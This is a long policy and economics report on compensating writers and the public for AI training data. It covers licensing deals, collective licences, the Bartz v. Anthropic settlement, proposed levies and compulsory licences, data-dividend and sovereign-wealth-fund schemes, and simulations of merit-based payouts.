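Large rights owners don't need a collecting society, because AI companies will negotiate with them individually. For example, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported a multi-year agreement on 30 November. PLS puts the known revenue since 2023 from licensing data for AI at $3.2 billion.

Little of this money reaches the writers. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) documents deals made between 2020 and 2025. The original creators got some of the money in 7 of the 24 major deals, and only intermediaries did in the other 17. News Corp's deal with OpenAI is worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services, and News Corp's journalists got no share.

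Jia and colleagues reached a similar result with a larger set of 73 deals, of which only six mentioned sharing revenue with contributors. Only one of those six had a publicly disclosed amount, which was $2,500. Outsiders can check little about these deals, since 57 of the 73 disclosed no price.

These counts probably make the situation look slightly worse than it is. Both sets include only deals that became public, and the News Corp journalists had already earned wages for their articles. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also list researchers published by Wiley among those who got nothing. However, a Boston College library guide reports that every academic publisher with an announced deal intends to pay authors according to their contracts. Both could be true if the royalties are small or late.

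The exceptions are creators whose contract or union obliged the seller to deal with them. HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 per title and split the money equally with the authors, who could see what they were getting. Journalists at *Le Monde* receive 25 per cent of its AI revenue because their unions were strong enough to demand it. *Copyright and AI in the UK* proposes giving authors, artists and performers a legal right to share in whatever their publishers and producers negotiate.

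Academic publishers differ as much in how they seek authors' permission as in how they pay them. According to the Boston College guide, some signed on behalf of all their contributors without consulting them, while others sent each author an agreement to accept or decline. A historian could therefore have a choice about one of her books but not another, depending only on who published each.

Reddit had neither a union nor royalty contracts to deal with. Jia and colleagues write that it had "banked" $203 million from data licences by early 2024, but that overstates what it had received. Reddit's prospectus for its stock market listing gives $203 million as the total value of contracts lasting two to three years. The prospectus also counts more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments on the site, so an equal division would have come to:

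- $203,000,000 ÷ 17,000,000,000 ≈ 1.2 cents per post or comment

A prolific user with 5,000 comments would have been due about $60. The users got nothing and had no vote on whether to sell.

Reddit doesn't own the copyright in what its users write, so it could never sue an AI company for infringing it, as Sag (2025) points out in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*. Sag adds that several of the famous deals are mainly about reliable access to a stream of content. Access to Reddit's content is valuable because Reddit controls the servers, and no change to copyright law would by itself give its users a share of that value.

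### Paying for each use

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a collective licensing scheme that began in September 2025, combines a technical standard with a non-profit society, the RSL Collective. RSL Standard's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025) named Reddit, Yahoo, Quora and Medium among the scheme's first supporters.

Website owners can join RSL Collective's *Collective License* by adding one line, which it provides, to robots.txt, a small file they already keep that holds instructions for the programs that copy web pages. The line offers the site's content for AI training in return for a royalty whenever an AI application uses that content to generate a result. Owners can ask for a credit and a link instead of money.

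A publisher can join the collective one month and leave the next, pays no dues, and stays free to make its own deals, according to John Boyden, its head of partnerships, in *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026). The collective plans to negotiate a percentage of AI companies' revenue and keep part of it for running costs, as ASCAP does.

In November 2026 the collective became the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC). *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a figure of more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms behind the launch. The first buyer was Yahoo, for its AI search tool Scout. Yahoo pays a blanket fee tied to revenue, but the ILC's co-founder Doug Leeds would not say how much (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*). According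 to an extract from the same article published by Deck (2026), a publisher's share of the fee depends on how much of its content the tool uses, how the tool uses it, and whether the answer credits the source. Checking a fact against an article may earn the publisher less than more visible uses.

The Yahoo deal is progress for an idea that had no paying customer a year ago. But it is a weak test of whether the big AI developers will pay, because Yahoo is itself a publisher and was one of RSL's founding supporters. The analytics firm Mather Economics estimated on launch day that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue. Yahoo's fee is undisclosed, so outsiders cannot compare it with that estimate.

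Payment for each use also suits search better than training. When Scout looks up a page to answer a question, Yahoo can record the page. There is no such record when a chatbot answers from what it learned in training, so a royalty for each use would need a reliable way to trace the answer back to its sources.

The market seems to be moving towards uses that are easier to count. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) interviews Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 deals and finds that training is becoming less common in them. This is bad for the many people who each contributed a little data, because a forum post from 2014 is more likely to have shaped a model in training than to be cited.

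### Sag's objection

Industry groups cite these deals as evidence that developers could license their training data. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), for example, lists deals to show a strong and growing market. Sag, a law professor, doesn't think the deals show this. Like Zuckerberg, he reasons that any one work adds little to a model, and he concludes that a licence is worthwhile only when a single seller holds clear rights to a very large collection. There are few such sellers, and together they do not have enough text. The *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train its model Llama 3.

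The figure measures how fast one newspaper publishes, but a collective licence is meant to pool many sellers. If the paper had published at its present rate since its founding in 1851, it would take about 1,800 archives of that size to fill the corpus.

Pooling does not rescue the idea entirely, as the UK scheme's numbers suggest. Suppose that each of its 250 publishers supplied 1,000 books of 100,000 words, which is a lot for a small press:

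- text in the store: 250 × 1,000 × 100,000 = 25 billion words ≈ 33 billion tokens
- share of a 15-trillion-token corpus: ≈ 0.2 per cent

Sag is right that nobody could train a leading model from scratch on what the societies can offer, but it has other uses. A developer may want a few thousand medical textbooks to fine-tune a model for doctors, and finding and paying hundreds of small publishers one by one would be tedious. West hopes to save developers that work, and he points out that British societies have been clearing rights like these for 40 years.

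Sag also argues that a society for language models could not pay by use, as ASCAP does, because nobody can reliably tell which works influenced an answer. He says it would send most of the money to large owners who already have deals, and he compares it to a tax or to the medieval sale of indulgences.

The comparison is fair for any scheme that promises a royalty for each use of trained knowledge. But the societies could pay on another basis. HarperCollins paid a flat sum for each book, and the *Bartz* settlement did much the same. Flat payments are crude and harder to defend as a reward for what each author contributed, but an author can still understand the offer and turn it down. A society loses that advantage only if it spreads the money over people who never agreed to anything, and its payments then start to look like a levy.

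The European Parliament is more hopeful about licensing than Sag. In a non-binding resolution of 10 March 2026, it asked for voluntary collective licences in each sector, open to individual creators and small firms, and rejected a general licence that would let developers train on everything for a flat payment. Voluntary licences preserve the owner's right to refuse, but they leave out everyone whom no collecting society represents. Sag accepts that licensing is plausible when a system quotes or closely paraphrases a page it has just retrieved, and that the impossibility of licensing everything does not decide whether training is fair use.

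### Members, bystanders and people with nothing to sell

A small magazine publisher that opts into the UK scheme comes close to giving consent. Its permission is specific, because it can allow retrieval and forbid training, and it would lose only the income by refusing. It knows what kinds of use it is agreeing to, but not which companies will buy, since West hopes to sell to start-ups as well as the major developers. The publisher can easily withdraw from retrieval, because the system can stop looking up the magazine's pages, but withdrawing from training affects only later models.

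The freelancer who wrote for the magazine is in a weaker position. If she sold her copyright, the publisher alone decides whether to license her articles. If she kept it, her contract may still let the publisher license them, and she may learn of the licence only when a payment arrives. Her mandate to ALCS would count as consent if the society asked her about AI, explained the uses and let her decline some of them.

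The main problem for non-members under an extended licence is that they may not know about it. The 3,000 illustrators can leave without losing anything, and the law can require the society to let them out at any time. But an illustrator can't opt out of a licence she has never heard of, and under the GDPR's standard of a clear affirmative act, her silence doesn't count as agreement. Good publicity would help, and a letter to every illustrator would help more, but a society that could write to all 3,000 could ask them to join and would not need the extension.

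A collective licence is still better for an illustrator than a developer copying her pictures without telling her. Even if she discovers the licence late, she can claim her money, withdraw, and complain to a named organisation.

No collecting society represents people who have no rights to license, such as volunteer moderators. Forum users do have their posts, but the platform already holds wide rights to those, and only the platform can edit its robots.txt file. When Reddit supports a collective, it decides for everyone who has posted there. RSL Collective's *Fair Compensation for Publishers and Creators* promises all "content owners" the right to control who trains on their content and for what purpose. In practice the website operator exercises that control, and it can leave the collective the next month if it dislikes the terms. Users can delete their posts, but the companies that bought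 them may already have copies.

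## What happens when payment replaces permission?

Collective licences leave out people who never joined a society and people who have nothing to license. A government can reach more of them by letting AI companies train without asking anyone, as long as they pay. American musicians already work under a rule like this. Once a songwriter has released a song, any band can record its own version without her permission if it pays a royalty at a rate the government sets.

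A compulsory licence pays the songwriter but gives her no power to refuse. A levy works similarly, except that companies pay into a fund rather than paying the owner of a particular work. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, both are liability rules.

### A levy on selling models

Copyright owners in the EU can currently opt their work out of text and data mining. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper from the European think tank Open Future, proposes that owners lose the right to opt publicly available work out of AI training, and that AI companies pay a share of their revenue in return.

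A company would owe the money when it sold access in the EU to a model that had learned from publicly available content. It would owe the same amount wherever it was based or trained the model. Researchers would owe nothing. Neither would a developer that released a model under an open-source licence, although the charge would apply once somebody sold access to that model. Tying the charge to sales should make it easier to enforce, because a regulator may never see what happens in a data centre abroad but can more easily see sales to customers in the EU.

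The companies would pay a percentage of their EU revenue from model access into a single European fund. The larger part would go to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects, which look after much of the public material that models learn from. Open Future leaves the size of the shares open. Suppose that AI companies earned €20 billion a year from model access in the EU and paid 2 per cent of it, and that the fund gave a quarter to the institutions and half of the rest to 3 million authors and performers:

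- the fund: €20,000,000,000 × 0.02 = €400,000,000
- the institutions' quarter: €100,000,000
- the authors' and performers' half of the remainder: €150,000,000
- each of 3 million people: €50

Most writers now get nothing from AI companies, but €50 a year would make little difference to them. A writer could not sign away her claim in a contract, and the law would require a collecting society to collect the money for her.

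Owners who wanted to keep their work out of training would have to put it behind a paywall or some other access control, where AI companies would still need a licence to use it. This suits a newspaper with subscribers, but it is much worse for a poet who posts her work online for anyone to read, because she would have to shut out her readers to keep AI companies out. A forum user could not put up a paywall, since only the platform can do that.

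The poet would be giving up a right that protects her poorly. Pasquale and Sun write that many AI companies have ignored robots.txt, and she is unlikely to find out if they do. A government could instead enforce reservations better. Open Future's scheme would also leave her some control, since it covers only training. The existing rules would still apply when a chatbot looks up a page to answer a question.

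Some developers favor a levy, including the French AI company Mistral, which called for a European one earlier in 2026. Open Future consulted Mistral and another developer, Black Forest Labs, but says the proposal is its own. A levy would give European developers legal certainty about their training data and would also bind their larger American rivals, so it addresses the collective action problem that worried Dario Amodei in 2021.

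Contracts can't bind developers who refuse to sign them. GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, uses no data without a licence, and Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* describes its payment system as a levy reinvented by contract. The commentary argues that the large commercial developers, whose revenue would make such a system worth running, would never join voluntarily.

In December 2025, India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory blanket licence in a working paper, which has no legal force by itself. Under the licence, developers could train on published work for a set payment, and owners could not withhold their work. According to Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons*, the payment would depend on revenue, and collecting societies would pass it on to registered rightsholders. Bot Populi objects that this does nothing for the wider stock of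 public knowledge. The registration rule would also favour a novelist whose publisher handles the paperwork over a blogger who has never heard of a collecting society.

### A levy with an opt-out

Pasquale and Sun propose combining payment with a limited right to refuse. An author who documented that an AI company infringed her copyright could make the company remove her work from its databases. A central authority would charge AI companies a levy and distribute it to copyright owners who had neither objected nor sold a licence. The scheme could begin with the largest companies.

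Having to document infringement makes this opt-out much weaker. Most authors in the ALCS survey did not know whether anyone had used their work to train AI, so they would have had nothing to document. Removing a novel from a database also would not change a model already trained on it.

Pasquale and Sun want a levy partly to protect AI development itself. They compare AI to a parasite, which can live with its host for a long time but sometimes overwhelms it. If cheap AI output drives writers out of work, developers will run short of good new writing to train on.

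### Paying for the next book

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned an economic study that puts this worry into a model. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, compares four policies:

| Policy | Existing works open to training | Money for new works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | All | None | Creators may produce less |
| Free use with an opt-out | All except those whose owners opt out | None | Less data, and no reason to create more |
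| Licensing market (opt-in) | Only those that owners license | Licence fees | Making so many deals is expensive, so developers get a selective set of works |
| Compulsory licence | All | A royalty at a set rate | Someone has to set the rate, and administration has to be cheap |

In Peukert's model, AI is worth more to people when developers can use more of the existing works and creators keep adding new ones. Royalties encourage new work, but administration uses up part of the money, and AI companies pass most of the cost on to their customers. Peukert adds up the gains and losses for creators, AI companies and users. A compulsory licence has the highest total under most sets of assumptions, and free use with an opt-out has the lowest.

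This result depends on how much AI needs new work. If models performed well when trained only on existing writing, a royalty would raise prices with little benefit, and free use would look better. The result also depends on collecting societies not spending too much of the money and on the authority setting a sensible rate. Cheaper dealmaking would favor the licensing market. Peukert published the economic model as an online dashboard so that people can change assumptions like these and see whether the ranking changes.

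The evidence that AI could use up its own supply of training data is mixed. Several of the studies Peukert reviews found that activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell markedly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That supports the worry about supply but only weakly supports royalties. People answered questions there for free. Many may have left because programmers had started asking a chatbot instead, and paying for answers would not bring those questions back.

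Peukert says the purpose of payment is to encourage future work, not to reward existing work for its own sake. On this view, there is no reason to pay the woman who explained boiler repair in 2014 unless the money gets her to write something else. Peukert lists choice as an advantage of a licensing market, but the ranking of policies gives little weight to owners who would turn the money down and counts their refusal mainly as lost data.

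Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) also criticize both extremes in *Market Design for AI*. Free use pays creators nothing, and in their model strong copyright also gives creators too little reason to do good work. This weakens the case for relying on copyright alone, but it doesn't show that a levy would do better.

### Paying only for the worst losses

Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that AI companies and copyright owners cannot negotiate because there are too many works. Full copyright then protects creators from harm but deprives developers of training material, and having no copyright does the reverse. The better rule depends on how much harm creators would suffer and how much their work improves the model. Gans shows that judging uses after they occur, as American courts do when they apply fair use, can leave society better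 off than either rule.

In an article for a wider audience, Gans asks whether the worst losses could be identified and compensated. If a chatbot gave away the substance of a specialist newsletter and half the subscribers cancelled, the publisher could show what it had lost and claim the money. A forum user who had lost no income would get nothing.

Gans accepts that lost profits are hard to measure and that smaller creators may struggle to get their due. He also acknowledges that the approach undercuts moral rights, an author's claim over what happens to her work even if no money is at stake, and suggests that an opt-out might preserve them. The opt-out would be almost the only part of the scheme that mattered to diffuse contributors.

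### The Bartz settlement

The $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement also pays people afterward, but it pays the same for every book, whatever its owner lost. The money is for Anthropic's pirated downloads, not for training. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that Anthropic said neither pirated collection was in the training data of any model it has released commercially. If that is right, some authors are being paid for pirated copies that Claude never learned from.

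The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the number of eligible books at 482,460. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and its owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, so most of them led to no payment. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes an author who got no payment for three of her books because her first publisher had failed to register them.

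In Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), the authors' lawyers explained how they would work out the first payment. Anthropic had paid all but $450 million by then, and owners had claimed 449,731 books:

- money in hand by mid-November, with interest: ≈ $1,083 million
- lawyers' fees, expenses, awards to the three named authors and a reserve for costs: ≈ $92 million
- left to share: ≈ $991 million
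- each claimed book: $991 million ÷ 449,731 ≈ $2,204

After the lawyers take their remaining share, Anthropic's last $450 million should add about $930 per book before interest. That would bring the total to about $3,100 per book, slightly more than the usual estimate of $3,000, partly because some owners never claimed and the court cut the lawyers' fees to about 6.8 per cent of the fund.

According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments were due in the week of 23 November. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reported on 28 November that money was arriving and that the novelist Courtney Milan had received hers. The administrator is holding back payments for books whose owners disagree about how to divide the money, so less than the full $991 million will have gone out. Anthropic's last payment is due within 30 days of its 19 November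 stock market listing, or by around 19 December.

The settlement does not permit any future use. Owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's copying of these books up to 25 August 2025, but can still sue over anything the company did after that, and over anything its models have produced. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. The Authors Guild contrasts the settlement with a proposed one over Google's scanning of books, which a court rejected in 2011 partly because it would have released future claims.

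Keeping those claims may not give authors much control over training, since Alsup's ruling allows training on lawfully bought books. But Faisal reports that another group of authors sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, in late November over the same pirate libraries.

Owners could choose to claim the money or to exclude themselves and keep their right to sue. Letters and emails reached people connected with 99.5 per cent of the books, but only 350 valid requests for exclusion came back, covering 1,802 books. About 31,000 books have neither a claim nor an exclusion. Their owners have given up the right to sue over the past copying and will receive nothing unless the court accepts a late claim. An owner who never opened the letter is in much the same position as the illustrator who has never heard of the licence that covers her pictures.

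### Who gets the author's money

The Bartz money goes to whoever owns the rights. A self-published author keeps the whole payment for a book. If a publisher shares the rights in a novel or a trade book, the default is an even split, which gives the author about $1,102 from the first payment. TAA's *Next Steps in Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2026) explains that textbook authors were the only group without this default, so their shares depend on their contracts. According to Faisal, the Authors Guild says many publishers are contesting authors' shares for out-of-print books.

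Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the game Dungeons & Dragons, owns about 400 of the listed books outright. It has said it will pass its share, about $1.2 million, on to the writers. But it didn't have to, and a writer who signs over her copyright can't count on the publisher to share the money.

Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, argued in October 2026 that AI payments in general could bypass creators (summarised in Rijo, 2026, *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*). The European Parliament has called AI companies' infringement of copyright a violation of creators' fundamental rights. Izyumenko points out that the relevant human rights treaty protects authors' interests, whereas copyright often belongs to a publisher, record label or film studio that acquired it from them. Stronger copyright may therefore bring in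 more money without raising creators' earnings, even if lawmakers defend it in creators' name.

Izyumenko considers two ways around this, a general levy on AI to fund culture and a legal right to payment for each creator, and finds weaknesses in both. One problem with a cultural fund is that it could pay for a new theatre without giving anything to the playwrights whose scripts trained the models. A personal right to payment is more likely to reach them, but only if they can't sign it away. A first-time novelist will usually sign a publisher's standard contract, and if she could waive her AI payment, the contract would probably include the waiver.

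Open Future's proposal rules out such waivers. The legal scholar Christophe Geiger also wants the money to go directly to authors. According to Infojustice, he would replace the EU's opt-out with a compulsory payment for commercial training. Europe already has exceptions that allow a use without permission in return for a fee, and some split the money equally between authors and producers.

Publishers could respond to an unwaivable share by offering smaller advances on new books. They couldn't do this for books already under contract, so the protection would work best for older work. The novelist could not sell her right to be paid, but she would have no right to refuse the use.

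### Reaching more people, and letting them refuse

A compulsory scheme can reach people whom no company would bother to negotiate with. Open Future argues that licensing happens between the largest AI developers and the largest rightsholders, and leaves out small creators and small developers. A levy would let a start-up train legally without hiring a team to negotiate licenses, and give an illustrator with no agent or union some legal claim to the proceeds.

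Replacing permission with payment may still leave some of the people whose data trains AI unpaid. Forum users have no collecting society to pass the money on to them, and equal shares would be tiny anyway. Paying an open knowledge project would help keep it running but wouldn't pay the volunteers who wrote its pages. Payments to authors and performers would leave out moderators and annotators.

When a set fee replaces the right to refuse, how much people lose depends on why they think they are owed something. A writer who wants a wage for her work may be content with the fee if it is high enough. But the fee is no remedy for a writer who objects that nobody asked her, and she also loses her legal complaint because the law now allows the use. A fee set by an authority can't reflect how strongly a particular person objects.

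Many people seem to want the right to refuse more than they want to use it. Most authors in the ALCS survey expected to be able to opt out of any AI licence. When YouTube's Content ID system finds a copy of someone's work in a video, the owner can block the video or earn money from it, but Peukert reports that more than 90 per cent of claims ended with the owner earning money. In the Bartz settlement, exclusions covered about 0.4 per cent of the books.

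Neither case closely matches AI training. YouTube's owners were mostly dealing with other people's videos, and an author who stayed in the Bartz settlement was accepting money for past piracy, not agreeing to training. If a similar pattern held, though, developers would lose little data to an opt-out, and there would be a good case for adding one to a levy. Peukert's study doesn't rule this out, because none of its four policies combines a royalty with a right to opt out. If very many people refused, developers would lose a lot of data, and a compulsory licence could prevent that only by overriding their refusals.

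## How would a data dividend be raised and shared?

Levies paid to creators still leave out moderators, annotators and most forum users. A data dividend would reach them by using profits from systems built on the public's data to pay everyone or to spend on the public's behalf. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, brought the idea into politics with a 2019 speech calling for people to share in the wealth that companies create from their data. Vincent and Hecht (2023), in *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, point out that this wealth could mean the value of everyone's data together or of each person's data separately.

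Anyone designing a dividend has to choose how to raise the money and how to pay it out. The two choices are mostly independent, since a tax on AI companies could fund equal cheques, schools, or royalties worked out person by person. With equal cheques, the arithmetic is simple:

- $1 billion among 340 million US residents: ≈ $2.94 each
- $1 billion among 8 billion people: 12.5 cents each

Paying every US resident $100 a year would take $34 billion a year.

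### Taxing companies that depend on data

Newsom's speech prompted a group of scholars and practitioners, the California Data Dividends Working Group (2020), to propose a state tax on companies based on their "data dependence", meaning how far their business relies on collecting and storing user data. California would take its definitions from its existing privacy law, collect the tax much like corporate income tax, and also tax sales of personal data. Vincent (2026) explains that the plan would have used the number of users as a proxy for data dependence. That is a poor measure for AI, because a company that sells a model to a few hundred banks may have trained it on as much web data as a company with a popular chatbot.

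In *The AI Dividend*, Raghavan and Schneier (2023) proposed charging organisations with more than $10 million in annual revenue a fee on every word their generative AI produced, with similar fees for images. The Commerce Department would divide the money equally among US adults every quarter. In a blog version, Schneier set the starting fee at a tenth of a cent per word and expected it to raise a couple of hundred dollars per person each year. At that rate, raising $200 a year for each person would require about 550 generated words per person per day.

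One of Schneier's readers calculated that the fee would multiply the price of text from one of OpenAI's cheaper models by about 350. Companies would probably make their models less wordy, and customers would use them less, so the fund would collect less than the fee multiplied by current output. Raghavan and Schneier thought most uses would still be affordable with a fee 100 times the cost of generating the text, but the reader's figure is well above that.

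A product would be exempt from the fee only if all the data it used were private and the creators had explicitly granted AI rights. A company that licensed 99 per cent of its data would therefore pay as much per word as one that licensed none.

Vincent's 2026 proposal, a "presumptive commons-rent tax", would reward partial licensing. Economic rent is income above what a business needs to keep operating. Vincent would presume that part of the rent from a capable AI system comes from common data, such as Wikipedia, public code and forum posts, and let the company produce evidence to reduce that part. In Vincent's example:

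- annual rents from the system: $10 billion
- taxable base if half is presumed to come from common data: $5 billion
- taxable base if the company shows that half of the data behind the system's abilities came from licensed or similar sources: $2.5 billion

Vincent does not set a rate for taxing these amounts. At 20 per cent, the company would owe $1 billion without the evidence, or $2.94 per US resident if shared equally, and $500 million with it, or $1.47 each.

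To earn the reduction, the company would list its data sources and document how it obtained each one and how much it used it. It would also run experiments that remove or change some of the data, to show which sources the model's abilities depend on. Independent auditors would review this evidence under rules set by the tax authorities.

Vincent designed the tax partly to answer economists who worry that taxing computing power or automation would discourage investment. A company could avoid this tax by paying for its data, without having to build a weaker model. But the starting figure of 50 per cent is a placeholder, because nobody has measured how much of a model's value comes from data and how much from chips and engineering. Companies could also try to avoid the tax by training on text generated by another model that had learned from the web. Vincent would prevent this by applying the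 obligations attached to the source data to synthetic data as well, and accepts that the scheme would fail if companies gained control of the auditors.

### Taking shares instead of cash

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. His U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware, large models or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10 per cent would then own 5 per cent.

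The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's value at current share prices and proposes an annual payout of 5 per cent:

- yearly payout: $7 trillion × 0.05 = $350 billion
- per US resident: $350 billion ÷ 340 million ≈ $1,029

People would receive that much only if Congress spent the whole payout on cheques. The bill also allows spending on health care, education and housing, and lets Congress decide the split. Payouts must not require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would have to come largely from company dividends. Most big technology companies pay out far less than 5 per cent of their value each year.

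Sanders's office adds that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. But a fund that owned half the shares would bear half of those losses. Payments could also vary from year to year, as they have in Alaska, where a state fund built on oil revenue paid residents a dividend of $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 each in 2025.

A one-off tax on existing shares takes wealth from current owners without directly making future investment less profitable, as long as investors believe it won't happen again. But the bill would also require a company to give the fund an equal number of shares whenever it issued more to raise money or pay staff. New investors would then offer less for each share, making it more expensive to raise money for data centres. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*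 (2026) also notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

Sanders introduced the bill, S. 4825, on 18 June 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee that day. In August BillTrack50 (2026) listed a single sponsor and no later action. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, although Sanders could introduce it again.

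OpenAI proposed a milder version in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a policy paper published in April 2026. It called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces. According to Corsummit's *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*, AI companies would supply part of the starting money, and the fund would invest in a mix of assets, including businesses outside AI. Citizens would qualify for the money whether or not they had contributed data.

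By July, OpenAI was discussing a more specific offer to give the US government 5 per cent of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and reported that the goal was for other AI companies to do the same. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part. A 5 per cent stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $150 billion. Paying out 5 per cent of that each year would come to $7.5 billion, or about $22 per US resident.

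RadicalxChange suggests raising money through partial common ownership. An AI company would declare a price for its most capable model, pay an annual fee based on that price, and have to sell the model to anyone who offered that price. At a 5 per cent fee, a company that valued its model at $10 billion would pay $500 million a year. Declaring $4 billion instead would cut the fee to $200 million, but someone could then buy the model for $4 billion. The right to buy could belong to the government alone, as it did when Taiwan used a similar system for land from 1954 to 1977. RadicalxChange acknowledges an important weakness in that the highest bidder may be whoever can extract the most revenue from the model, which the public may want to prevent.

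### Who gets the money

The main proposals combine these sources of money with different recipients.

| Proposal | Source of money | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| California Data Dividends Working Group | Tax on data-dependent companies | Californians, through education, public wifi and computing, or savings schemes |
| Raghavan and Schneier | Fee on AI output | US adults, in equal cheques |
| Vincent | Tax on rents presumed to come from common data | National funds or, ideally, one global fund |
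| Sanders's bill | Half of the shares in large AI companies | Americans, through cheques and public services |
| OpenAI | Fund started partly by AI companies | US citizens, each with a stake |
| RadicalxChange's data equity | Shares in AI models | People whose work trained the models |

Most of these plans would pay people in one country for data from all over the world. An annotator in Kenya who had ranked thousands of answers would get nothing from a US fund, while an American who had never been online would get a full share. Vincent and Hecht point out that paying equal shares still puts a value on data. If California paid only its residents, it would in effect value every resident's data equally and everyone else's at nothing.

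Raghavan and Schneier reply that American data is the most valuable for models used in America, and that other countries can charge their own fees. National fees work better for Germany than for a small country with few paying AI users, even though people there may have written a lot of the training text. Vincent would prefer a global fund but thinks it more realistic for national funds to give part of their income to global public goods.

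Contributor equity would pay people for their data wherever they lived. The 2021 memo that circulated at Anthropic proposed it, and RadicalxChange now wants Congress to make it easier to bargain for. Writers, photographers and other rights holders may be breaking US competition law if they negotiate as a group. RadicalxChange would exempt them, as a 1922 law exempted farmers' cooperatives, and send failed negotiations to binding arbitration. The exemption would cover people with rights to license, so it would do little for moderators and annotators.

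The sums could be much larger than in a $1 billion fund, because a company's share price reflects the profits that investors expect for many years. Suppose that contributors received 10 per cent of a company worth $3 trillion and divided it by token, using the earlier corpus of 15 trillion tokens:

- contributors' stake: $300 billion
- novelist with one million tokens: $300 billion ÷ 15 million = $20,000 in shares
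- forum user with 20,000 words: ≈ $530 in shares

These are one-time amounts, and somebody would first have to identify the writers. Contributors might not keep their shares for long. When Russia gave citizens shares in state companies in the 1990s, well-connected buyers soon acquired them cheaply. RadicalxChange uses this example to argue that a collective body should hold the public's shares. The same problem could arise with contributor equity, since a forum user with $530 of it could be just as quick to sell.

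### Paying by merit

Dividing the money by token ignores how useful each text was. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, simulated dividends that tried to account for this. They trained small models on each of ten datasets, which had between 242 and 420,000 training examples on subjects such as household income, heart disease, spam and product reviews. The models sorted things into categories, such as spam and not spam. The researchers then scored each example by whether it helped or hurt the model, using influence functions, which estimate how a model would change without a given example.

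Some scores were negative, and the researchers assumed that a dividend could not ask people to pay in. They therefore tried four ways of turning scores into money. To see how these differ, suppose that five people share $100 and that their scores are −10, −1, 0, 1 and 2:

| Payout rule | −10 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift: subtract the lowest score from every score | $0 | $21 | $24 | $26 | $29 |
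| Absolute value: drop the minus signs | $71 | $7 | $0 | $7 | $14 |
| Clipping: count negative scores as zero | $0 | $0 | $0 | $33 | $67 |
| Binning: double pay for anyone at or above the median | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25 | $25 | $25 |

The person who did the most harm gets the most money under the absolute value rule. The reason is that a misleading example can help developers find a mistake in their model or data, but it is hard to imagine voters accepting the rule.

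Vincent and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone gets the same, to 100, when one person gets everything. The index for income in the United States was 39.1. In some simulations, the absolute value and clipping payment rules produced scores of around 80. In the household income data, these rules paid a small group 25 to 50 times the average.

The shift rule paid people almost equally when each had supplied one example. On Amazon and Yelp reviews, where one person could write many, it worked much like a fixed payment per review, so the most prolific reviewers took most of the money. Adding up each person's scores before applying the shift rule brought the Gini index down to 1.6 or less. Payments were then nearly identical, so dividing the money equally without calculating any scores would be simpler and cheaper.

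Three of the datasets recorded people's age and sex, and one also recorded race. For each pair of groups, the researchers divided the lower median payment by the higher, so 1.0 means no gap. The average ratio was 0.24 for clipping, 0.56 for absolute value, 0.70 for binning and 1.0 for shift. Under the absolute value rule, the median man in the household income data received 2.5 times as much as the median woman. In the German credit data, the median person under 40 received 1.5 times as much as the median older person.

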